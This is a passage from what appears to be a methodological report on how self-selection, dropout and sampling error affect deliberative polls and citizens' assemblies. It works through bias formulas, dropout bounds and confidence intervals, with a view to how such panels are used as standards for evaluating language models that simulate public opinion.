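Suppose 4 percent of invitees accept, and a policy has 60 percent support among accepters and 50 percent among refusers. True support is 50.4 percent, so the bias is 0.96 × 10, or 9.6 points, at any panel size. Judged against the panel, a model whose simulated citizens showed 60 percent support would seem to match the public perfectly, while one that showed the roughly correct 50 percent would seem to be ten points off.

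Raising the acceptance rate does little to reduce bias if the gap between people who accept and people who decline stays the same. With a gap of 10 points, the bias is 8 points at a 20 percent acceptance rate, which is typical for deliberative polls, and 5.6 points at 44 percent, one of the highest rates on record. Narrowing the gap helps much more. With a gap of 2 points, the bias is only 1.9 points even when 4 percent accept.

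The panel's answers can't show how people who accepted the invitation differ from those who declined. If all we know is that 4 percent accepted and 60 percent of them support the policy, we know that at least 2.4 percent of the population supports it and at least 1.6 percent does not. True support could be anywhere from 2.4 to 98.4 percent. Narrowing that range requires data or assumptions about the people who declined.

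In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that expresses the same error in terms of a correlation:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the data cover, in this case the acceptance rate. σ is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population, about 0.5 for a yes-or-no question with an even split. ρ is the correlation between accepting the invitation and supporting the policy, which would be close to zero if chance alone decided who accepted.

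In the example, the square root is 4.9, so an error of 0.096 requires a correlation of only 0.039. The low acceptance rate multiplies the correlation almost fivefold, so even one that would be negligible in most research produces a large error here.

The identity also gives an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average:

effective sample size = f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

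In the example, even if the organisers questioned every accepter in the country, the result would be no more accurate than a random sample of 27 people. A panel drawn from the accepters is slightly less accurate because it adds random error. A panel of 100 is about as accurate as a random sample of 22 people, and a panel of 500 is about as accurate as one of 26.

Figures from Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, suggest that a correlation of this size is realistic. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households, home to about 60,000 eligible people, 2.9 percent of whom joined the pool. Flanigan and colleagues report that only four of the 1,715 volunteers in their analysis were "not at all concerned" about climate change. This group's share of the population would have entitled it to 6.5 of the 110 seats, or about 100 people in the pool, roughly 25 times as many as volunteered. Putting these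 figures into Meng's identity gives a correlation of −0.04. This is probably close to a worst case, since the trait is interest in the topic itself.

### What quotas on attitudes can correct

The think tank Terra Nova's *Convention Citoyenne pour le climat* (2020) recommends taking people's prior position on the question into account during recruitment. Climate Assembly UK did this by setting quotas for concern about climate change, but the French organisers decided against it. Fabre and colleagues point out that organisers can take the population's age and education from the census, but have no equally reliable source for its attitudes.

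Attitude quotas can remove a large part of the bias. Suppose half of the public is worried about AI, and 6 percent of worried people accept an invitation but only 2 percent of the others. Three quarters of the pool will be worried. Suppose also that a strict AI law has these levels of support:

| Group | Accepters | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 64% | 60% |
| Not worried | 44% | 40% |

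Support is 59 percent in the pool and about 50 percent in the population, so a panel drawn at random from the pool would overstate support by almost 9 points. A quota that gives each group half the seats brings support on the panel down to 54 percent. The remaining error of almost 4 points comes from the gap in support between accepters and refusers within each group, which the quota cannot change.

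The quota can also be filled only if enough people volunteer. In the British case, seating all four unconcerned volunteers would have left the group two or three seats short. At the same rate of acceptance, finding seven would have required inviting more than 100,000 people, and all seven would have had to serve. They would also have been an odd sample of the unconcerned, since almost everyone else who shared their view would not have volunteered.

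### Weighting and estimated chances of acceptance

An evaluator can also correct the result afterwards by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Spada and Peixoto object that this is hard to justify in a mini-public, where every member's vote should count equally. The objection is strong for an assembly's decisions but weaker for research, because someone who compares a model with the answers to a deliberative poll can weight the questionnaires without changing anybody's vote.

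Like quotas, though, weights don't account for unrecorded traits, and they cannot undo the effects of a skewed discussion. If the few sceptics on a panel changed their minds because they were outnumbered, tripling the weight of their final answers only amplifies opinions the skewed panel helped form.

The most refined correction is the one by Flanigan and colleagues, who estimate each volunteer's chance of accepting. The organisers know the traits of the people in the pool but not those of the people who ignored the letter. Flanigan and colleagues therefore compared the Climate Assembly UK pool with 1,915 British respondents to the European Social Survey, who stood in for the whole population. They assumed that a person's chance of accepting is a baseline multiplied by one factor for each trait:

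chance = baseline × factor for age × factor for education × …

The estimated baseline chance of accepting was 8.8 percent. Someone with a factor of 0.5 for education, 0.6 for place of residence and 1 for every other trait would have a chance of 8.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 2.6 percent. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to accept.

The selection algorithm then makes each volunteer's chance of a seat inversely proportional to their estimated chance of accepting the invitation. The lowest estimate in the pool was 0.78 percent, so that volunteer was 3.7 times as likely to get a seat as one with the average chance of accepting, 2.9 percent. On average, every group with a recorded trait came within one seat of its proportional share.

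Flanigan and colleagues also simulated the whole process in an artificial population of 60 million. Under their algorithm, everyone had nearly the same overall chance of serving, whereas under an older one some people had less than half their fair chance. But the simulation treated the estimated chances of acceptance as the true ones, so it shows that the algorithm works if the estimates are right but doesn't test the estimates themselves.

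These estimates may well be wrong for individuals. Two women of the same age, education, ethnicity and region get the same estimate, even if one enjoys political arguments and the other dreads them. The main analysis also left out concern about climate change, because too few volunteers were unconcerned. For a panel on AI, the estimates would be much more useful if the sign-up form and a good national survey asked the same questions about using and trusting AI.

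### Higher pay, home visits and short questionnaires

Some practitioners expect higher pay to solve the problem, but the evidence is mixed. The French convention offered its members a daily allowance, compensation for lost income, travel, accommodation and childcare, and a letter to their employers, yet people without the baccalauréat were still underrepresented. Bechtold and colleagues cite American research in which large payments, or the chance to meet a member of Congress, increased participation by around 14 percent. In the Swiss survey, offering a gift made people less willing to attend an assembly, though free drinks and snacks made them more willing.

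Pay probably helps people who cannot afford to lose a day's wages, but it doesn't help those who hate meetings or think politicians will ignore the result. Spada and Peixoto also warn that large payments could create new biases, for example by attracting people who mainly need the money.

Familiarity with mini-publics may not raise acceptance. Spada and Peixoto found rates of 3 percent for an assembly in Belgium and 7.5 and 10 percent for two in Ireland, both countries with long experience of mini-publics. The rate was 17.5 percent in Bologna and 44 percent in Georgia, where such assemblies were new. Compulsory service would not remove the bias entirely, since American juries still have too many white, older and more educated members.

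Recruiters who visit randomly chosen addresses can reach people who throw away official letters or do not answer calls from unknown numbers. In France, 85,100 of the contacted numbers gave no response, compared with 6,600 explicit refusals. Recruiters at the door can also explain what the event involves and answer worries about speaking in public. But people can refuse at the door too, and recruiters will still miss those who are rarely at home or distrust strangers.

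Recruiters can also use a visit or a reply card to put one or two questions about the topic to people who decline. Their answers would give a direct estimate of the gap in the bias formula. Apouey and colleagues could not do this for the French convention, because the research team formed only as recruitment was ending. They note that researchers can at least question people who were interested but did not get a seat. This would show how the final selection changed the panel, but little about the people who never answered, because those questioned had also said yes to the recruiters.

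## Tracking dropout and uneven participation

A panel that meets every quota on the day of the draw can still lose members before it gives a verdict. If the people who leave hold different views from those who stay, the result is biased in the same way as when people decline an invitation. But organisers know much more about members who drop out than about people who decline. They have each member's traits from the sign-up form, and often the answers to a first questionnaire, so an evaluator can work out how much the losses could have biased the result.

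### Where panels lose people

The effect of a loss depends on when it happens:

| Point of loss | Takes part in the discussion | Counts in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first day | No | No |
| Between sessions | In part | Usually not |
| At the final vote or questionnaire | Yes | No |
| Attends but hardly speaks | Mostly as a listener | Yes |

When someone withdraws before the first day, as 16 of the French climate convention's 191 recruits did, an alternate can take the seat and hear everything. A member who leaves halfway through has already argued with the others and may have changed some of their minds, so the verdict may reflect that person's influence even though it doesn't include their vote.

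Attendance totals can hide how many members missed part of an assembly. Suppose 95 of 100 members attend each of six weekends. If the same five people are always absent, 95 members attend every weekend, but if absences are random, only about 74 do. An evaluator therefore needs a record of who attended each session.

### Which members drop out

In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) combined the records of 3 assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Dropout rates were substantially higher among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education. The pattern was largely the same in both countries, although a different organisation ran the assemblies in each.

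Assos and colleagues suggest that most people drop out because something goes wrong at the last minute, such as an illness, a babysitter cancelling, an extra shift or a car breaking down. People with more money can more easily come anyway. This seems plausible, but the records list people's traits without giving their reasons for dropping out.

The rates also depend on when the count starts. In two of the US assemblies, many people declined or did not reply when told they had been selected. Assos and colleagues left these people out because the organisers may have had problems contacting them, and included their replacements instead. Some of the traits are also measured roughly. For the Canadian assemblies, they partly inferred income from how many flights a person took each year.

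Uneven dropout between demographic groups may distort a verdict less than one might expect. Suppose a panel of 100 has 20 members under 30, of whom 70 percent support a policy, and 80 older members, of whom 50 percent do. Support on the full panel is 54 percent. If a quarter of the young members and only 5 percent of the others leave, support falls to 53.3 percent. An evaluator could correct this error by giving the remaining young members more weight. Dropout is more harmful when it depends on opinion, for example when members who distrust the organisers leave and members of the same age and education who trust them stay. Evaluators can't tell from the records how often this happens.

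### How organisers choose alternates

Organisers have to choose alternates before they know who will leave, because they can't recruit someone for a multi-day event on its first morning. According to Assos and colleagues, some organisations draw a second panel in the same way as the first and pay its members to attend the first day. Others draw a larger first panel, with extra places for groups whose members they expect to drop out.

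Assos and colleagues developed an algorithm to do this with fewer people. It first uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, with the formula that Flanigan and colleagues used for the chance of accepting an invitation. It then simulates 300 sets of dropouts by tossing a weighted coin for each member. Finally, it looks for the group of alternates that would leave the smallest quota gaps on average, assuming that the organisers make the best use of the alternates once they see who is missing.

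The algorithm measures the gap for each quota by dividing the number of people the panel is over or under by the quota's upper limit, then adds up the gaps. If a panel needs 19 to 21 women and has 17, the gap is 2 ÷ 21, or about 0.1.

The algorithm chooses alternates as a group because finding the best match for one person at a time can fail. If an older graduate and a young non-graduate drop out, and only young graduates and older non-graduates are available, every alternate matches each missing person on exactly one trait, so individual matching would rate them all equally. But one alternate of each kind would restore both quotas, whereas two young graduates would leave the panel with too many young people and too many graduates.

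In simulations where the estimated chances of dropping out were correct, the algorithm needed only half as many alternates as panel members to do as well as an organiser who could choose from the whole pool after seeing who had left.

The results were less clear for the people who really dropped out of the three US assemblies. Two simpler methods, a scaled-down second panel and person-by-person matching, usually left larger gaps. But the full algorithm did best in only one assembly, which was also the only one where the estimated chances of dropping out were close to the actual pattern. In the other two, a version that gave everyone the same chance of dropping out did better, although in one of these only one person dropped out.

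Better records would probably improve estimates of who will drop out. Assos and colleagues could use only 7 of the 25 assemblies to estimate members' chances of dropping out, because the others had recorded different traits. They also had no data on how far members lived from the venue, which organisers believe matters. Until such records exist, organisers can use the version that assumes every member is equally likely to drop out, which needs no estimates and still beat both simpler methods in the simulations.

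The algorithm selects alternates without a lottery, so it could unfairly give volunteers from groups that rarely drop out a better chance of joining the panel. Volunteers might also find it easier to get a place by misreporting their traits.

### When members leave together

Assos and colleagues assume that members drop out independently of one another. This is reasonable for illnesses, but a snowstorm or a rail strike can keep many people away at once. Suppose a panel has ten young members, each with a 20 percent chance of dropping out. The panel will lose two of them on average, whether or not they drop out independently. If they do, the chance of losing five or more is only about 3 percent. If they are all students and would all miss the panel because of the same exam, the chance of losing all ten is 20 percent.

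*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) allows for such correlations and for errors in the estimated chances of dropping out. Its algorithm chooses a somewhat larger panel at the start instead of separate alternates. The user sets how far off the estimates may be. If the limit is 15 percentage points, someone with an estimated 20 percent chance of dropping out could have a true chance anywhere from 5 to 35 percent. The algorithm then looks for the panel that does best under the worst pattern of dropout that fits these limits and the expected total number of dropouts.

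To make this problem solvable, the algorithm first allows a volunteer to count as a fraction of a panel member, such as 0.3. It repeatedly adjusts these fractions to guard against the most damaging pattern of dropout. A random procedure then selects the panel, and a volunteer with a fraction of 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of being chosen. Organisers can set a minimum and a maximum for these chances, though a narrower range leads to larger quota gaps.

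The paper compares this method with a version of Assos and colleagues' algorithm that selects a whole panel, using six Australian assemblies. With an allowance of 15 points, the new method came closer to the intended panel size in five of the six. In the sixth, which had a target of 51, it left an average of 46.5 members after dropout, compared with 50.9 for the older method. Both methods far exceeded the target of 49 in another assembly, where the new method averaged 63 members and the older one 68.

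The new method was less successful at meeting the other quotas. Its fractional panels did better than the older method once the errors in the estimates were large, but rounding them to whole people widened the gaps. Overestimating these errors also tended to worsen the results more than underestimating them.

The simulations drew each person's dropout independently because computing the worst correlated pattern was impractical. They therefore test how well the method copes with wrong estimates, but only the theory covers people dropping out together, as in a snowstorm.

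### How far dropout can move a verdict

Quotas describe who remains on the panel. An evaluator also needs to know how different the verdict could have been if everyone had stayed.

Suppose 50 of a panel's 500 members leave and 56 percent of the remaining 450, or 252 people, say yes to a proposal. If all 50 leavers would have said no, support on the full panel would be 252 out of 500, or 50.4 percent. If they would all have said yes, it would be 302 out of 500, or 60.4 percent. These figures are called worst-case bounds, because they hold whatever the leavers think. If d is the share of members who left and p is support among those who stayed, the bounds are

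lowest possible support = (1 − d) × p

highest possible support = (1 − d) × p + d

The range of possible support in the original panel is as wide as the share of members who left. At 10 percent dropout, a majority of the original panel is certain to support the proposal only if more than 55.6 percent of the remaining members do. At 20 percent dropout, the threshold is 62.5 percent. These bounds describe only the original panel and don't include the additional error from sampling and self-selection.

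Averages are just as sensitive to dropout. On a scale from 0 to 10, if 10 percent of the panel drops out, the full panel's average could lie anywhere in a range one point wide, depending on the missing answers. That range is almost five times the 0.21-point fall in hostility that Wali and Tayyab used to test language models, so we could conclude little from a shift of that size if a tenth of the panel were missing.

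An earlier questionnaire can narrow the range considerably. Suppose all 500 members answered the same question before the discussions. Of the 450 who stayed, 270 said yes and 180 said no. One in five on each side then changed their minds, which produced the 252 final supporters. Of the 50 who left, 15 had said yes and 35 no.

If the leavers had also changed their minds at a rate of one in five, 19 of them would have ended up in favour, and support on the full panel would be 54.2 percent. Nobody can be sure of that rate. But suppose that no more than two in five on either side would have switched:

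- In the least favourable case, 6 of the 15 supporters switch and none of the opponents do. Support is then 261 out of 500, or 52.2 percent.
- In the most favourable case, 14 of the 35 opponents switch and none of the supporters do. Support is then 281 out of 500, or 56.2 percent.

The range is now 4 points wide instead of 10. Its width is the share who left (0.1) multiplied by the highest rate of switching the evaluator considers plausible (0.4). If a language model's simulated citizens showed 53 percent support, that figure would be three points below the published 56 percent but still within the range.

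The example also shows that dropout can hide a change of opinion or look like one. Among the 450 people who answered both times, support fell from 60 to 56 percent. Comparing the final figure with the 57 percent support among all 500 members before the discussions hides most of this fall. Researchers who use the change as a standard should calculate it for the same people, and remember that it describes only those who stayed.

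### Why replacements may not restore the verdict

In the example, organisers could replace the 50 leavers with alternates of the same age, sex and education. The panel would again have 500 members and meet its quotas. But if the alternates thought like the members who stayed, final support would still be 56 percent, compared with the best estimate of 54.2 percent for the original panel.

Replacing members who leave works well if, among people who share the traits the organisers recorded, the reason for leaving is unrelated to opinion. If a young graduate leaves because she has flu, another young graduate can probably take her place without harm. Replacement fails if she leaves because she thinks the briefing was biased, since the alternate shares her recorded traits but was willing to stay after hearing the same briefing.

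Replacing members who leave can also make dropout harder to see. If a final report lists 500 members and 500 votes, readers have no reason to compute any bounds. Organisers should publish how many original members left and when, and keep those members' first answers. Alternates may still be worth having, because they bring arguments that would otherwise be missing.

### Recruitment and retention in America in One Room

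America in One Room had hardly any dropout in the usual sense but a large loss before the event. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, took a sample of registered voters from AmeriSpeak, its standing panel of households that have agreed to answer surveys. It assigned them at random to a group that could be invited to the event or to a control group that would only answer questionnaires. The event took place in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives these numbers:

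| Stage | Invited group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first questionnaire | 2,741 | 1,101 |
| Attended the event | 526 | not invited |
| Answered the second questionnaire | 523 | 844 |

Almost all attendees (99.4 percent) completed the second questionnaire. They filled it in just before they left on Sunday, which probably helped. The control group had no event at which to fill it in, and 257 of its members (23 percent) did not answer again.

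After the discussions, 57 percent of participants favoured a wealth tax on the richest taxpayers. The three missing participants hardly affect this result, because support among all 526 was between 56.7 and 57.2 percent whatever those three thought.

By contrast, 2,215 of the 2,741 people in the invited group never came to Dallas. The same calculation, applied to what all 2,741 would have thought after such a weekend, gives a range of 11 to 92 percent. Nobody seriously expects the truth to lie near either end, but a retention rate of 99.4 percent does not narrow this range.

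Some people were missing even before that, because they never joined AmeriSpeak. Dennis, Dutwin and Costanzo (2020) give a response rate of 34 percent for recruitment to the panel. Multiplying this by the 19 percent of the invited group who attended gives a combined rate of about 6.5 percent, and the true rate is lower if some panel members ignored the first questionnaire. The lab describes AmeriSpeak as covering about 97 percent of American households, but that is the share NORC could have sampled, not the share that joined.

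The people who stayed at home also answered the first questionnaire, so an evaluator can compare their answers with those of the people who attended. This measures part of the self-selection, which is rarely possible. If the attenders were 5 points more favourable to a policy at the start than those who stayed at home, they would be 0.81 × 5, or about 4 points, more favourable than the whole invited group. The comparison would still not show whether those who stayed at home would have reacted to the discussions in the same way.

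### What the control group can correct

The control group shows how opinions would have changed without the event, for instance because of the news. Researchers subtract the control group's change in opinion from the participants' change. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but they were less comparable by the end, because participants had to be willing to spend four days discussing politics in Dallas, while the control group only had to be willing to fill in a second questionnaire.

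To keep the full benefit of random assignment, researchers would need second answers from everyone in both groups, including the 2,215 people who did not attend. They could then compare the whole invited group with the whole control group and divide the difference by the share of invited people who attended. This gives the effect on those who attended, if the invitation alone changed nobody's opinion.

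*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports how participants' views moved on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans and Democrats, with all answers on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The control group's views hardly changed between the first two questionnaires, but this result covers only the 844 people who answered both.

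The last column below shows how far the 257 lost members of the control group would have had to move, on average, for the whole control group to shift as much as the participants did. It assumes that the other 844 did not move.

| Issue | Before | After | Ten months later | Shift needed among lost controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 5.0 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 4.3 |
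| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 2.3 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 1.0 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | 0.6 |

This objection does not undermine the shift on immigration. The lost controls started near the middle of the scale, so an average move of 5 points to the left would have taken them to the extreme. A move of 0.6 points on the environment is much more plausible. A researcher who scores a model on whether it reproduces the participants' shifts should therefore give the environment far less weight than immigration.

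### The follow-up after ten months

In July 2020, 491 of the 523 participants answered the policy questions again. Most of the shifts on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had disappeared, and once Fishkin and colleagues took the control group into account, little of the overall change seemed to remain. They did not repeat the policy questions in the two later rounds, around the presidential election.

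Dropout alone can't explain why the shift on immigration faded. Even if all 32 missing participants had held the most liberal view possible, the average would have been 3.76 instead of 4.01, and about half of the original shift would still have disappeared.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading does not undermine the poll as a form of public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. On that view, a model should be compared with the answers from the end of the weekend. But those answers reflect short-lived opinions, and a model that matched them perfectly would have been more than 0.8 points away from the same people's views on immigration the following summer.

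### Members who attend but hardly speak

In America in One Room, participants met in groups of about 13 for 90-minute sessions. If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have had just under seven minutes. If one person talks for 20 minutes, the other 12 average less than six minutes each, even if the moderator says nothing.

A participant who hardly speaks still counts fully in a deliberative poll. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that participants give their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, free of pressure to go along with the crowd. Silence during the discussion therefore leaves no data missing, and the worst-case bounds do not apply.

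A member's silence can still affect the verdict, because the other members don't hear what that person would have said. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls that tested information separately from the rest of the process. People who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. If discussion is what changes opinions, the verdict can depend on which members speak.

Suppose 150 of 500 panel members hardly speak, and 180 of the other 350 oppose a rule that would limit the use of AI in setting workers' shifts. The quiet members include many shift workers, who know what it is like when software changes their hours overnight. If hearing about that experience would have persuaded one in ten of those 180 opponents, the silence lowered final support for the rule by 18 people, or 3.6 percentage points, even though the quiet members' own votes were counted.

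If the quiet members have much the same experience and arguments as the talkative ones, their silence probably makes little difference. A good briefing can also supply some of the missing arguments. But quiet members have less influence on what experts discuss, because the small groups agree on which questions to ask the experts. Silence matters more in a citizens' assembly, where members write the recommendations together and someone who never speaks has little say over what goes to the final vote.

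Moderators can invite quiet members to speak, but an evaluator should check whether this worked. With a recording or transcript, the evaluator can easily measure how long each member spoke and compare speaking time by age, sex, education and first answers. If people who started out against a proposal spoke half as much as its supporters, the debate was uneven, even if every member stayed to the end and filled in the questionnaire.

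## Putting a confidence interval around a verdict

Even a panel with no refusals and no dropout would differ from the public by chance. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, describe the ideal form of sortition as a uniform lottery, in which everyone in the population has the same chance of a seat. If everyone drawn also serves to the end, the panel is a simple random sample, and the confidence interval depends only on the panel's size and result. This interval is usually too narrow for real panels, which fall short of the ideal, but it is still useful as a minimum width. A claim that is too uncertain for an ideal panel is normally too uncertain for a real one of the same size.

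### The interval for a percentage

If n people answer a yes-or-no question and a share p of them say yes, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 60 supporters on a panel of 100, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The textbook 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from 50.4 to 69.6 percent. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that the results of repeated samples roughly follow.

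*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this interval is less reliable than most users believe. If 50 percent of the public supports a policy and the panel has 40 members, the interval contains the true figure in only 91.9 percent of samples. It misses about one time in twelve instead of the intended one in twenty. A panel of 17 does better, at about 95 percent. This happens because the number of supporters has to be a whole number, so a small change in panel size can determine whether the interval from a fairly common result contains the true figure or just misses it.

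The textbook interval is worst when the vote is unanimous. If all 40 members vote yes, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent, even though 40 votes can't prove that nobody in the country disagrees.

For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a very similar alternative. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, considers every possible level of public support and works out the standard error that each level would produce. It keeps the levels that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the panel's result. With x supporters and z = 1.96, this gives

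centre = (x + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)

distance from the centre to each end = z√n ÷ (n + z²) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

Since z² is about 3.84, the centre of the interval is roughly the level of support the panel would have shown with two more supporters and two more opponents. For 60 supporters out of 100, the centre is 59.6 percent and the interval extends 9.4 points either side, from about 50 to 69 percent. For 300 out of 500, it runs from about 56 to 64 percent. For the unanimous panel of 40, it runs from 91 to 100 percent.

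A verdict of 60 percent from a panel of 100 is compatible with a public that is almost evenly split and with one in which supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one.

### Margins for panels of different sizes

The standard error is largest when opinion is evenly split. The textbook 95% margin of error is then ±98 ÷ √n percentage points, where n is the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many people.

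Hewitt and colleagues took their standard for chatbots from four American deliberative polls, which had 393, 523, 582 and 962 participants. The table gives the 95 percent margins for these polls, for the median mini-public of 40, and for assemblies of 100 and 150:

| Panel size | Margin for the whole panel (points) | Margin for a tenth of the panel (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 | ±49.0 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±31.0 |
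| 150 | ±8.0 | ±25.3 |
| 393 | ±4.9 | ±15.6 |
| 523 | ±4.3 | ±13.6 |
| 582 | ±4.1 | ±12.8 |
| 962 | ±3.2 | ±10.0 |

The margin for a tenth of the panel is always about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) as wide as the margin for the whole panel. The Wilson interval is somewhat narrower for very small groups, with a margin of 35 points for four people and 26 for ten, but still too wide to be much use. Even with 962 participants, a researcher can't tell which side has the majority in a group that makes up a tenth of the panel and splits 55 to 45. A claim that a model matches the views of young people or of an ethnic minority therefore needs a much larger panel than a claim about the whole public.

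The table also shows which questions are close, meaning that the panel's interval includes the dividing line, usually 50 percent. The Wilson interval excludes 50 percent exactly when the result is further from 50 percent than the margin in the table. For a majority to pass this test, a panel of 40 needs at least 27 supporters, a panel of 100 needs 60, and a panel of 523 needs 284, or 54.3 percent. The 57 percent support for a wealth tax in America in One Room passes.

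Greater precision requires a large sample even when the population is small. Spada calculates in *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations*, written with Peixoto, that a margin of error of 2 points requires more than 2,000 people in a population of 20,000.

### How often a panel has the wrong majority

When researchers score a model by whether it takes the majority's side, they need to know how often the panel's majority differs from the population's. If 55 percent of the public supports a policy, a random panel of 100 will have a majority against it in 13 percent of draws and will split evenly in another 5 percent. If half of the ties count as errors, the panel is wrong about one time in six.

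The next table gives this chance, in percent, for other panels and levels of support:

| True support | 40 members | 100 members | 500 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 40 | 34 | 19 |
| 55% | 26 | 16 | 1 |
| 60% | 10 | 2 | less than 0.1 |

When the public is split 52 to 48, a panel of 40 is only slightly better than a coin toss at identifying the majority, and even a panel of 500 is wrong almost one time in five. At 60 percent support, a panel of 100 nearly always identifies the majority, although its estimate of the percentage may be off by almost ten points.

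These errors can raise or lower a model's score. On a question with 55 percent support, a model that took the public's side would disagree with about one in six panels of 100, which limits the agreement score any model could reach. A model that took the other side would agree with those panels by chance.

### Intervals for a change of opinion

Participants in a deliberative poll answer twice, so each person's second answer can be compared with their first. In the earlier dropout example, support among the 450 members who stayed fell 4 percentage points, from 270 people to 252, because 54 supporters became opponents and 36 opponents became supporters.

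If b people switch to yes and c people switch to no, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

In the example, the standard error of the change is 2.1 points. That gives a margin of error of 4.1 points and a 95 percent interval from a fall of 8.1 points to a rise of 0.1. The margin for the final level of 56 percent is 4.6 points. If the organisers had questioned one random sample of 450 before the event and a different one afterwards, the margin for the change would have been 6.4 points.

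The interval for a change is often narrower because a panel that happens to contain too many supporters will tend to overstate support both times, and subtracting one figure from the other removes most of that error. In the formula, the uncertainty comes mainly from the number of people who switched, which excludes the 360 who gave the same answer twice.

When opinion is about evenly split, the interval for the change is narrower than the interval for the level only if fewer than about a quarter of the panel changes sides. *Biostatistics* gives a medical example in which a larger share did. Of 156 patients with a spinal condition, 63 could walk more than 500 metres before surgery and 80 could afterwards, a rise of 10.9 points. Between the two measurements, 37 patients improved past the 500-metre mark and 20 fell below it. The margin of error is 9.3 points for the change and 7.8 points for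 the level after surgery.

Researchers often report a test of whether there was any change. The McNemar test divides (b − c)² by b + c, which gives 5.07 for the patients. If surgery made no difference, a result at least this large would occur by chance 2.4 percent of the time. As *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* explains, researchers usually use one variance formula for the test and another for the interval. The test assumes no real change, so its formula leaves out the term (b − c)²/n. For the patients, the standard error is 4.84 points in the test and 4.76 in the interval. The difference rarely matters, but in a borderline case the interval can exclude zero even though the test result is not significant.

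For answers on a scale, the researcher subtracts each person's first answer from their second, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error of the average change. Suppose answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 3 both times, and the first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8. The differences then have a standard deviation of 3 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 1.9. With 523 participants, the margin of error is 0.26 points for the average answer and 0.16 for the average change. If the standard deviation of the answers stays the same, the change has the narrower interval whenever the correlation is above 0.5.

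Subtracting the change in a control group, as Fishkin and colleagues did for America in One Room, makes the estimate less precise because it adds the control group's sampling error. With 844 controls whose changes varied as much as the participants' did, the margin in the last example would grow from 0.16 to 0.21.

All of these formulas treat people's changes of mind as independent. This is reasonable for patients, but participants in a discussion persuade one another, so the true interval for a panel's change is probably wider.

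### When a verdict needs an interval

Claims about the panel itself have no sampling error and need no interval. If 60 of 100 members voted for a proposal, then 60 percent of that panel supported it. The same applies to the claim that a model agreed with this panel's majority on eight of ten questions. A government that has promised to debate whatever an assembly recommends also needs only the vote count.

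A verdict needs a confidence interval when it is used to support a claim about more than the panel itself, such as what the public would think after the same process or whether another panel would have reached a similar result. Two ideal panels of 100, drawn from an evenly split public, can easily differ by up to 14 points because each has its own sampling error.

The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that runs citizens' juries, makes no claim to statistical representation, according to *Sample Size for Mini-Publics* (Carson, 2017). It wants citizens to see "people like me" making the decision, and Carson finds that juries of 35 to 43 people consistently achieve this. That may be a good reason to trust a jury, but a researcher who uses such a jury's verdicts as evidence of the public's values is making the statistical claim that the organisers declined to make, and so needs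 a confidence interval.

The interval also applies only to what people would think after a similar process. At the French climate convention, 59.7 percent voted for a lower motorway speed limit. That is 9.7 points above an even split, more than the margin of error of 8.0 points if about 150 members voted. National surveys found no majority for the measure, but they do not contradict this interval because they did not measure opinion after such a process.

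### Many questions from one panel

A panel usually answers many questions, and the chance that every interval contains the true value falls as the number of questions grows. Hewitt and colleagues used 65 proposals. If each of 65 results has a 95 percent interval, about three of the intervals will miss the true value on average, even with ideal panels, and nobody can tell which ones.

When one panel answers all the questions, its sampling errors tend to be correlated across them. A panel that happens to include too many conservatives will probably lean the same way on taxes, immigration and climate policy. A model's agreement with the panel on all three may result from that one sampling error, so a researcher should not treat 65 questions put to one panel as 65 independent tests.

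The Bonferroni adjustment, a simple remedy, divides the acceptable 5 percent risk of error by the number of questions. With 65 questions, each interval then extends 3.36 standard errors from the result instead of 1.96, and the margin for a panel of 523 grows from 4.3 to 7.4 points. The chance that at least one of the 65 intervals misses the true value is then at most about 5 percent, however strongly the answers are related.

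Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, worked out how quickly a panel must grow to keep the same accuracy on more questions. They measure the gap between panel and population by how far, on average, the panel's answers would have to move to match the distribution in the population. On a yes-or-no question, this is simply the difference between the two percentages. For the gap to be at most ε on all of ℓ questions at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough for the panel size to be a constant multiple of

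(1 ÷ ε²) × (log ℓ + log(1 ÷ δ))

The required panel size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. With the Bonferroni adjustment, a margin of 10 points requires about 96 people for one question, 283 for 65 and 391 for 650. Improving accuracy increases the panel size much faster, since halving the margin ε quadruples it.

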